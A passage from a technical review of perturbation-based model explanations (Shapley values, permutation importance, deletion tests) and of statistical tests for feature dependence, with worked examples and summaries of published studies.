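Van de Wiel and colleagues assume that genes influence tumor stage and not the reverse. With genes (G), stage (D) and one other characteristic (C), this leaves three of the six possible orders: GDC, GCD and CGD. Stage never comes before the genes, so it gets credit only for what it adds to them. They used conditional draws for both versions:

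| Features | All orders | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender, age and tumor side | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Each column adds up to 0.254, the amount by which the model beats a random guess. The genes' share rises from about half to about two thirds.

This increase does not show that genes drive the disease, because the analysts assumed the direction when they chose the orders. That assumption is open to question, since most of the gene data are expression levels, which can change as a tumor grows. The authors warn against a causal reading without further assumptions. They decided against causal Shapley values because those require knowing whether the links with age and the other characteristics come from mutual influence or from hidden common causes, which doctors often don't know.

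### What fraud analysts do with the explanations

Some people use explanations to decide whether a prediction is right. Kumar and colleagues doubted that Shapley values help with this. They cited a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP software but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

In April 2026 Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported a larger test with eight kinds of Shapley value. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest credits. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

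The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average rating.

| Replacement | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Independent draw of each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Fixed at the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Fixed at zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
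| Uniform over the range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy figures differs reliably from 1. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% without making decisions more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people rely too much on a computer's advice. However, the 95% interval for accuracy with conditional explanations runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

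The study's researchers also ran a test similar to the loan experiment, removing features in order of importance and measuring how quickly the model became uncertain. Marginal and conditional values both averaged 0.16, whereas marginal values scored much better on the LendingClub data. The two tests measure different things, since a model can become less certain without moving toward the answer an applicant wants. Good scores on such tests also were not associated with higher clarity or confidence ratings.

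The results for conditional values need particular caution. The researchers approximated conditional draws by sampling background rows and giving more weight to those close to the case under review, rather than drawing from a fitted conditional distribution. To produce explanations quickly, they also trained a neural network to predict the credits. Its top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for marginal values but only 63% of the time for conditional values, so participants shown conditional values often saw a different leading feature than the slower calculation would have given. The study left out causal Shapley values because they take too long to compute for live fraud checks and need strong causal assumptions.

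## Whether off-distribution inputs distort explanations in practice

Both sides accept that marginal replacement creates inputs unlike the training data when features depend on one another. How much those inputs distort explanations is harder to determine, because nobody knows the correct explanation for real data. Researchers therefore simulate data from a formula they choose, fit a model to the data and compare the model's explanation with the formula.

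A score based on spliced rows can mislead because the fitted model predicts poorly on those rows, or because the rows have little to do with the analyst's question even though the model predicts well on them. In a simulation, the analyst can separate these two problems by computing scores from both the fitted model and the true formula on the same spliced rows. If the scores differ, the fitted model's errors are the cause. If they agree, any remaining objection is to how the replacement values were drawn.

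### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are all independent in one version, while in the other x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 through a Gaussian copula, which links them as correlated normal variables are linked but keeps each one uniform. For each version, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows, fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions (10 according to one figure caption).

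Since the features share a scale, the ranking should follow the coefficients, with x₁ to x₅ tied below x₉ and x₁₀. All three models gave this order when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still gave it, but the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉.

A second experiment lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied their correlation and the number of rows (from 100 to 5,000). In small samples, even weak correlations made the pair look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed the error for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones. With features ranked from least to most important, the pair's average rank should have been 4, but at strong correlations it never fell below 5.

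### Why linear regression is exempt

Hooker and Mentch prove that a linear model fitted by least squares avoids the problem. If the error is squared error, the expected permutation importance of feature j, per row, is

2βⱼ² × the variance of xⱼ

where βⱼ is the fitted coefficient. Replacing xⱼ with xⱼ′ changes the prediction by βⱼ(xⱼ′ − xⱼ), whatever values the other features have, so it makes no difference whether the new combination is realistic. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, which gives the factor of 2. The model's original errors add nothing to the expected change, because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Partial dependence and ICE plots are likewise straight lines with slope βⱼ.

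A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 2/12, or about 0.167, at any correlation.

The theorem guarantees that the score reflects the fitted coefficient, but not that the coefficient is accurate. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their estimated coefficients have about five times the variance they would have if the features were independent. The simulation has so little noise that this increase is barely noticeable.

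The exemption also does not apply if the regression includes products of features. With a term β₁₂x₁x₂, replacing x₁ changes the prediction by (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(x₁′ − x₁). This change depends on x₂, so unrealistic combinations can again affect the explanation.

### What trees and networks do between the data points

To see what goes wrong, Hooker and Mentch used an even simpler case, y = x₁ + noise, and fitted 100 random forests with 200 rows each. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on y but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forests' average prediction did not depend on x₂ near the real rows, but it depended on both features where there were no rows, with one feature high and the other low.

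A decision tree divides the space of feature values into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must also include some training rows, and these may be very different from a row that falls in the corner. Suppose a row has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1, and a shuffle changes x₂ to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1, and a tree that splits mainly on x₁ will return about 0.1. But a tree that has split on x₂ will group the row with training rows whose x₂ is high. Their x₁ is high too, so the tree may return 0.8. Such trees are common because a random forest chooses each split from a random subset of features, and x₂ is a good substitute for x₁. If a quarter of the trees behave this way, the forest's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.275, and the resulting error counts as importance for x₂.

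This explains why a useless feature gets credit, but Hooker and Mentch say it doesn't fully explain why x₁ and x₂ both gain in the ten-feature simulation, where they matter equally. They add that two features that rise and fall together account for more of the variation in y, so the trees split on one or the other more often. The extra splits reduce the flattening that averaging causes near the edges of the data. So some of the forest's overrating comes from how it fits real rows, not from extrapolation.

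Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the simpler data and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the real rows. If a prediction is right on average but has variance V from one fit to the next, its expected squared error increases by V. This added error tends to make a feature look more important. The networks' ICE plots followed the true relationship where there were data but could depart widely from it elsewhere.

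*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the journal version of the paper, also advises against permute-and-predict methods.

### A repetition of the test

Borgonovo and colleagues later repeated the ten-feature test, again with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. They also used conditional draws to calculate importance under the true formula. The table shows the scores for x₁ and x₂, which are equal because the two features are interchangeable in this test. The marginal score for the true formula comes from Hooker and Mentch's theorem.

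| Function and draw | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True formula, marginal | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| True formula, conditional | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Linear regression, marginal | about 0.167 | about 0.167 |
| Neural network, marginal | about 0.167 | about 0.167 |
| Random forest, marginal | about 0.167 | higher |

Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the ground truth. By that standard, shuffling overrates the pair about fivefold even with a perfect model, because shuffling x₁ in the true formula gives 0.167. This gap comes from the choice of draw: a conditional draw measures only what x₁ adds once x₂ is known, which is not much at a correlation of 0.9. Only the forest's excess over 0.167 shows a fitted model giving wrong answers.

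The neural network did better than in Hooker and Mentch's test, probably because it fitted the data better. Its mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. An error of 0.01 equals the variance of the noise, so the network had learned the formula almost perfectly. A network that has learned a linear formula this well can extrapolate like a linear regression. The two teams used different software, so the exact cause of the difference is unknown, but the results show that neural networks do not always overrate correlated features.

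### House prices and bike rentals

High accuracy on real data doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to a data set of 506 Boston house prices with 13 features. A linear regression that included the product of every pair of features extrapolated worst, even though it was the most accurate on test data. It explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest.

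Shuffling the feature for land zoned for large lots raised the regression's squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model then did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle to keep the new rows close to the real ones, the feature's importance, measured by this increase in error, fell to 0.72. The importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. A second way of restricting the draws still gave the zoning feature an importance of 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

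The SHAP values were just as strange. One house was worth $8,800 and the model predicted $6,000, but the property tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000. For some of the spliced inputs used to compute that value, the model predicted prices near −$1 million.

A random forest can't produce such predictions because it averages outcomes from the training data, which keeps its predictions within their range. Restricting the shuffles changed its importance scores much less than the neural network's. For the network, the highway-access feature scored about four times as high with free shuffling as with restricted shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless judge that extrapolation had little effect on the network. The drop in score can be consistent with that judgment because highway access and the tax rate are closely related in these data. Each has little information of its own, so its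 score would fall under restricted shuffling even if the network extrapolated perfectly.

The bike-rental comparison by Hooker and Mentch has the same ambiguity. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features by ordinary permutation importance and by a measure that trains a new forest after each shuffle. Many features ranked similarly on both, but temperature looked important by permutation importance and quite unimportant after retraining. Someone who chose features by permutation importance might have kept temperature instead of the year.

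This shows that the choice of measure can affect a practical decision, but not how much of the disagreement comes from extrapolation. The public data set also records the season and a "feels-like" temperature, so a new forest could predict well without the original temperature column, and temperature would score low on the second measure with or without extrapolation. The true formula is unknown, so we can't use it to separate the two causes.

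### Outliers created by splicing

Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values on a task where almost everyone would agree on the right explanation. They generated eight data sets with different amounts of noise, each with 10,000 rows and 20 features. The features in a row are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1, except that in 1% of the rows the first five features are readings of the opposite value. Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, on each data set, and the detectors classified every row correctly.

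A correct explanation of an outlier gives the first five features the five largest Shapley values. With marginal draws, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. With conditional draws, which the researchers could take because they knew the distribution, the failure rate was far lower.

Suppose the calculation has revealed ten of an outlier's ordinary readings, all close to 1. A marginal draw takes the other ten from a random row. About half the time, that row comes from the group whose readings are close to 0, so ten readings contradict the other ten. No real outlier has this much disagreement, so the detector raises an alarm before the calculation has revealed any of the five faulty readings. The features that really make the row unusual then add less when the calculation reveals them.

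A detector that raises an alarm when ten readings conflict with ten others is working correctly, even if splicing created the row, so a better detector would not remove the problem. Frye and colleagues instead attribute these errors to uncontrolled model behavior away from the data.

A second simulation supports this reading. Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of its two binary features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, and of the outcome as something like death. They fitted a decision tree that matched the data precisely. Averaged over the data, a feature's Shapley value is supposed to give its share of the model's accuracy. Both shares were positive with conditional draws, but the share for treatment was negative with marginal draws, as if the model would be more accurate without that feature. This happened because splicing gave too much weight to combinations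 that are rare in the data, not because the tree made errors in extrapolation.

They also found a large negative share in real data, for a neural network that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. Four of those measurements are weights and three are lengths, so they are tightly correlated.

### Tests that delete inputs

Researchers also use altered inputs to decide which explanation method is best. In a deletion test, they replace an input's features one after another, starting with those that received the most credit, and record how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order. Li and Ting used a deletion test to compare DFAX with SHAP.

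If deleting features makes the prediction fall rapidly, the method may have found the features that the model relies on, or the altered input may have become unfamiliar to the model. Sarpong and Commey note that this confounds the test, since the drop may have nothing to do with how important the deleted features were.

To test how much the replacement value matters, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025, *Back to the Baseline*) ran deletion tests on more than 15 explanation methods with over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with fixed values, noise, local averages or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking, but this was because they mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look familiar again. In these tests, 80% of the score came while the images were still far from any real photograph,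 whereas in deletion tests 80% came while the images were still fairly realistic.

They also found replacements that removed more information pushed images away from the data distribution sooner. Filling the gaps with plausible content from an image-generating model did not resolve this trade-off.

However, some of the disagreement has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. Picard and colleagues prove that even for a linear model, the best explanation method depends on the replacement. Suppose the output is x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (10, 2). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 6, so a method that ranks x₁ first scores better. If the analyst adds random noise instead, the effect depends only on the weights, 1 and 3, so a method that ranks x₂ first scores better. The two tests measure different things, and using realistic inputs would not make them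 agree.

### Retraining the model before testing it

In 2019 Sara Hooker (not Giles Hooker, of Hooker and Mentch) and her colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, to remove the confound. The analyst deletes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how much accuracy drops. The new model has seen altered inputs during training, so they are familiar to it. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests available, but it requires a full training run for every point on the curve.

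It found, surprisingly, that many popular explanation methods did no better than deleting features at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) reproduced this finding on three image datasets. All three methods it tested did worse than random deletion when the 90% of features with the highest credit were deleted.

They trace much of this to features with negative credit. Imagine a classifier that treats stripes as stronger evidence for a tiger than for a cat. The test deletes the stripes from pictures of tigers, where they get positive credit, but keeps them in pictures of striped cats, where they get negative credit. Stripes are then more informative about the label than they were before the deletion, because only cats have them, and the new model can use them to recognize cats with certainty.

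ROAR can also mislead when features are redundant. If a model uses one of two identical features and the explanation correctly identifies it, a model retrained without that feature can use the other and lose no accuracy. The test then measures what information is left in the data rather than what the original model used.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead and measuring how well a model performs with them. To stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its last layer, which can be about 100 times faster than retraining the whole model. Integrated Gradients came first in the new tests on all three small data sets, as they expected from theory. This is a weak check, because it assumes the theory is right about which method is best. Integrated Gradients also measures credit against a baseline, and the test uses the same baseline to delete features,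 which may favor the method. On a larger network, SwinT, Integrated Gradients did about as well as a random ranking.

### Misplaced confidence on altered inputs

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that classifiers often become miscalibrated when an explanation method replaces some of their inputs, and that this directly affects the explanation.

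They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the model's loss when every feature is replaced minus its loss when only the features in S keep their real values. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, then

predictive power of S = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − calibration error of f_S

Here f_S is the model's output when only the features in S are kept, and f_∅ is its output when no features are kept. The first term is the same for every S. The second is the information that the output still contains about the label. The third lowers the score of S if the model is overconfident or underconfident on the altered inputs, even if the features in S are informative.

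The table shows the largest calibration errors, in nats, that Decker and colleagues found across different shares of replaced features. They replaced features with averages in the tabular data and with zeros in the images. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by the same factor. ReCalX, the method Decker and colleagues propose, varies the factor with the share of features replaced.

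| Model and data | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, Pol data | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Simple neural network, credit data | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The largest error in the table is almost 0.69 nats, the information in a fair coin flip. Ordinary scaling made two of the four models worse, because it corrects confidence on real inputs, which may need a different adjustment from off-distribution ones.

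Recalibration also changed which features looked important. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features and retraining the model raised its loss by 33% when the features were ranked after recalibration, compared with 24% for the original ranking. The original ranking had therefore missed some useful features, although this test handles redundant features poorly, as described above.

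ReCalX changes a model's confidence but never which class it ranks highest, so it can't repair every bad answer. Calibration errors can also occur when features are independent. A prediction made with a feature's average value generally differs from the average of the predictions over that feature's values, so a fixed replacement can make a model overconfident.

### Does distortion need both dependence and a flexible model?

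Hooker and Mentch argue that permutation methods mislead when features are correlated and the model is flexible, and that neither condition is enough alone. The evidence mostly supports this for errors caused by extrapolation. If the features are independent, shuffled rows have the same distribution as real ones, so even a very flexible model receives no unusual inputs. If the model is linear, with no products of features, the theorem applies however correlated the features are.

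The combination can distort explanations but doesn't always, as the accurate network in the repeated test shows. Distortion also depends on whether the training data determine how the model behaves in gaps in the data, which can't be inferred from the type of model. The Boston regression's product terms make it flexible enough to fail there, while forests' errors are limited because their predictions are bounded.

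The claim does not extend to the other kind of distortion. In the outlier task, dependence between features is enough to make explanations misleading, because a good detector correctly flags rows spliced together from different data points. Fixed baselines can mislead even when the features are independent.

These experiments show that serious distortion happens, but they provide little evidence of how often. Researchers designed most of the simulations to expose the problem, often with correlations near 0.9, and the real examples come from a few public data sets. For a better estimate, researchers could start with a large, varied collection of real feature tables, to keep the dependence between features realistic. They could then generate outcomes from many known formulas, fit the models analysts normally use, and compare each model with its formula on the same spliced rows. The most useful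 result would be how often the top few features change, since analysts usually act on those. The comparison should leave out impossible rows, where any "true" outcome would be an arbitrary choice.

For models already in use, where no formula is known, an analyst can retrain the model several times from different random starting points. If the versions agree on real rows but not on spliced ones, the explanation depends on chance. Retraining would detect the fluctuations that Hooker and Mentch found in neural networks, but not errors that every version shares, such as the tendency of forests to average over distant rows. Detecting those errors requires real outcomes for rare but possible combinations of features. A lender, for example, could approve a small random sample of unusual applicants and record how much they repay.

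## How to detect dependence between features, including non-linear dependence

Marginal and conditional draws follow the same distribution when the features are independent, so an analyst can avoid the dispute by showing that they are. Many analysts check with a table of correlations, but Pearson's coefficient, the usual one, measures only how closely two features follow a straight line. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, list reading a correlation near zero as independence as a common mistake. Shuffling one column can produce many impossible rows even when every correlation in the data set is exactly zero.

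### Three data sets without correlation

Suppose X₁ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and X₂ = X₁². The only possible rows are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). X₁ and X₁X₂ both average zero, so the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is zero. Shuffling X₂ gives a row with X₁ at −1 or 1 the wrong value, 0, with probability 1/3, and a row with X₁ at 0 the wrong value, 1, with probability 2/3. The share of impossible rows is therefore (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9.

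In a harder case, X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and X₃ = X₁X₂. All three pairwise correlations are zero. For X₁ and X₃, for example, the average of X₁X₃ = X₁²X₂ is the average of X₁² times the average of X₂, or 1 × 0. But X₁ and X₂ determine X₃ exactly, and a shuffled X₃ almost never equals their product, so practically every shuffled row is impossible. Some of this dependence is still detectable in pairs of features. When X₁ is close to zero, X₃ usually is too, and their squares have a correlation of 0.5.

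In the earlier example of three coin flips, X₃ is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). No pairwise measure can detect this dependence, but shuffling X₃ makes half the rows impossible.

A good check for dependence has to detect non-linear relationships and compare one feature with several others at once. Distance correlation, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion and mutual information can all do both.

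### Distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, start from the distances between rows. Let X and Y be the two features, or groups of features, to compare. With n rows, the calculation is:

aₖₗ = distance between rows k and l in X

Aₖₗ = aₖₗ − (average of row k of the table a) − (average of column l) + (average of the whole table)

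Do the same for Y to get Bₖₗ. Then

V²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ Aₖₗ Bₖₗ

R² = V²(X, Y) / √( V²(X, X) V²(Y, Y) )

and R is the distance correlation. It lies between 0 and 1. In the population it is zero if and only if X and Y are independent, as long as both have finite averages. This works because V² is a weighted distance between two complete descriptions of a distribution, one for the actual joint distribution and the other for the joint distribution that X and Y would have if they were independent.

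The example with X₂ = X₁² is small enough to do by hand. Number its rows 1, 2 and 3. In X₁, rows 1 and 3 are 2 apart and the other pairs are 1 apart. In X₂, rows 1 and 3 are identical and row 2 is 1 away from each. For rows 1 and 2 in X₁, the centered distance is 1 − 1 − 2/3 + 8/9 = 2/9. The rest follow in the same way:

| Pair of rows | Centered distance in X₁ | Centered distance in X₂ | Product | Times it occurs |
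|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | −4/9 | −8/9 | 32/81 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 8/9 | −2/9 | −16/81 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |

The products add up to 72/81, so V²(X₁, X₂) = 8/81. The same calculation gives 40/81 for X₁ with itself and 16/81 for X₂ with itself. Therefore R² = 8/√640 ≈ 0.32 and R ≈ 0.56.

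For comparison, Székely and colleagues show that the distance correlation of two normal variables is 89% to 100% of the size of their ordinary correlation. Their formula gives 0.87 for the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, so a value of 0.56 is substantial.

Distance correlation has no settings to tune, but it depends on units when one side of the comparison contains several features. If income is in dollars and age is in years, differences in income are much larger than differences in age and dominate the result, so the analyst should put the features on a common scale first. The calculation also compares every pair of rows. A data set with 10,000 rows requires tables of 100 million distances, so analysts often use a random subset of the rows instead.

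### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) has the same structure, with similarities in place of distances. A function called a kernel measures how similar two rows are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−distance² / γ²)

which is 1 for identical rows and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. After centering the similarities for X and for Y as before,

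HSIC = (1/n²) Σ (centered similarity in X) × (centered similarity in Y)

*Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) defines the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) as a distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. For feature replacement, this is a distance between the distribution of real rows and the distribution of rows made by combining feature values from different real rows.

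A value of zero implies independence only if the kernels are of a type called characteristic. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at any bandwidth, whereas a linear kernel detects only linear relationships (*Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*, 2014). Gretton (2015) proved in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that it is enough for each variable's kernel to be characteristic by itself. An analyst can therefore use different kernels for an amount of money and a category.

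Any bandwidth works with unlimited data, but a poorly chosen one needs more rows to detect dependence. For X₃ against the pair (X₁, X₂) in the XOR example, the population HSIC is (1 − u)³/8, where u is the similarity of two rows that are 1 apart. With γ = 1, this value equals one standard deviation of the values that independent data would give by chance at about 5 rows, using the large-sample approximation. With γ = 10, it takes about 400 rows, because the kernel gives every pair of rows nearly the same similarity and behaves much like a linear one. A common rule of thumb is to set γ to a typical distance between rows.

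### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information, I, is also zero only under independence. Unlike the other two measures, it limits how far splicing can shift the average output, through the bound (b − a)√(I/2). If I is at most 0.02 nats, for example, the shift can't exceed 10% of the output's range.

If the features have only a few possible values, an analyst can estimate mutual information by putting the observed share of each combination into its formula. The estimate is too high on average because random variation in the counts looks like dependence. When there are enough rows, the excess is roughly (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n) nats, where n is the number of rows and r and c are the numbers of possible values, or combinations of values, for the two features or groups of features being compared. With 10 values on one side, 50 combinations on the other and 10,000 rows, independent data give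 about 0.022 nats, which is above the limit of 0.02.

Continuous features need a different method, since almost every combination occurs only once. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances to neighboring rows. For each row:

1. Find its k-th nearest neighbor, measuring the distance between two rows as the larger of their distances in X and in Y.
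2. Count the rows that are closer than that neighbor in X alone. Call this number nₓ.
3. Do the same in Y alone to get n_y.

The estimate is

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average over rows of [ ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are independent, many rows that are close in X are far away in Y, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly dependent, rows that are close in one are close in the other too, so the counts stay near k and the estimate is high.

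Estimating the entropies of X, of Y and of the two together separately, then combining them, probably leaves errors that don't cancel, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains. Kraskov and colleagues therefore use the distance from the joint space for all three counts. In their tests, the estimate was zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations.

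The analyst has to choose k. A larger k makes the estimate fluctuate less, but it averages over wider neighborhoods and can miss fine detail. The systematic error typically depends on k/n. The method also assumes that rows are spread fairly evenly within each neighborhood. This assumption fails when the rows lie along a thin curve, the case that *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) addresses. With 1,000 rows and k = 3, the formula cannot give more than about 5.7 nats, even for X₃ = X₁X₂, where the true value is infinite. This underestimate does no harm because the bound on predictions is already useless at 2 nats.

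Underestimates are more dangerous when one side contains many features, because even the nearest neighbors are then far away and the estimate can be near zero despite real dependence. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call mutual information computationally intractable for long, continuous inputs and replace it with a bound.

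### The permutation test

All three measures fluctuate from sample to sample, and the distance correlation of a finite sample is almost always positive even when the features are independent. The analyst therefore needs to know what values chance alone would produce. To test feature j against the other features:

1. Calculate the chosen measure between column j and all the other feature columns together.
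2. Shuffle column j, leave the other columns alone and calculate the measure again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say B times.
4. Count the shuffles whose value is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (1 + B).
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most the chosen level, such as 0.05.

If column j is independent of the rest, the original order is one of many equally likely orders, so its value is no more likely than the others to rank near the top. The rate of false alarms is therefore at most the chosen level for any number of rows. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that this holds for HSIC and for bounds on mutual information.

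A tiny example shows the whole calculation. Take six rows of the data set with X₂ = X₁², two of each kind. X₂ then contains two zeros and four ones, and a shuffle can place the zeros in 15 ways:

| Values of X₁ in the rows that get the zeros | Number of ways | V² |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 (the real data) | 1 | 8/81 |
| Both −1, or both 1 | 2 | 20/81 |
| 0 and either −1 or 1 | 8 | 5/81 |
| −1 and 1 | 4 | 2/81 |

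Three of the 15 arrangements give at least 8/81, so the p-value is 3/15 = 0.2. Six rows are too few to reject independence, even though X₁ determines X₂ exactly.

More rows solve the problem. Székely and colleagues also give a large-sample rule that needs no shuffles. It rejects independence at the 5% level when nV², divided by the product of the average distances in X and Y, exceeds 3.84. In this example the ratio is n/4, so about 16 rows are enough to reject independence.

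They prefer permutation tests for small samples, and their simulations support this. With five heavy-tailed variables on each side and the false-alarm rate set at 10%, a classical likelihood ratio test falsely rejected independence 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 9.8% to 10.6% for the permutation test.

The test assumes that the rows are interchangeable. Repeated records of the same customer and measurements taken in sequence violate this assumption. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly can look dependent, because neighboring rows repeat nearly the same information.

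### Training a classifier to recognize spliced rows

If marginal replacement preserves the joint distribution, nobody can tell real rows from spliced ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a test. We label the real rows 0 and the spliced rows 1, mix them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should stay near 50%.

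With equal numbers of real and spliced rows, if the features are independent, the number of correct answers on m held-out rows follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, like heads in m coin flips. For 1,000 held-out rows, an accuracy above about 52.6% rejects independence at the 5% level. This calculation treats the rows as independent, so the same record should not appear in both its real and its spliced form. One can avoid this by using half the records as real rows and splicing the other half, and by separating training from test records before any shuffling.

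The best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between real and spliced rows:

| Data | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ = X₁² | 4/9 | 72% |
| X₃ = X₁X₂ | 1 | 100% |
| XOR | 1/2 | 75% |

If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the distance is at least 0.2, so splicing could move some model's average output by at least 20% of its range. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, because the classifier may be poor.

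The choice of classifier matters in all three examples. A logistic regression stays at 50%, even with the square of every feature and the product of every pair as added inputs. It can learn only from differences in the averages of these terms, and splicing leaves those averages unchanged. Decision trees can also fail on XOR, because the predictions don't improve until the third split, and an algorithm that stops when a split brings no gain never reaches it.

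A more flexible classifier finds more patterns but needs more training rows, which leaves fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance of detection. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test at the 5% level detects the difference 41% of the time with 200 held-out rows and 94% of the time with 1,000.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also tried the method on a curved relationship, with x drawn from a normal distribution and y = cos(δx) plus noise. A small neural network needed the fewest rows to detect the dependence, and a nearest-neighbor classifier worked best when δ was large and the curve oscillated rapidly. The kernel method in the comparison was a version of HSIC that is faster but loses some power, so the result doesn't show that classifiers beat full HSIC. They also say that tests designed specifically for independence may be more powerful.

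Accuracy counts a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. With equal numbers of real and spliced rows, an ideal classifier's odds that a row is real equal P(row) / Q(row), where P is the real distribution and Q the spliced one. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over real rows, is the mutual information. In the XOR example, each row that occurs in the real data has probability 1/4 there and 1/8 in the spliced data. The odds are 2 for all of these rows, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

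Real classifiers are not ideal, but a standard inequality still gives a lower bound:

I ≥ average of ln(odds) over real rows − ln(average of the odds over spliced rows)

On held-out data this estimates a value that the mutual information can't fall below, in the units that the bound on predictions needs.

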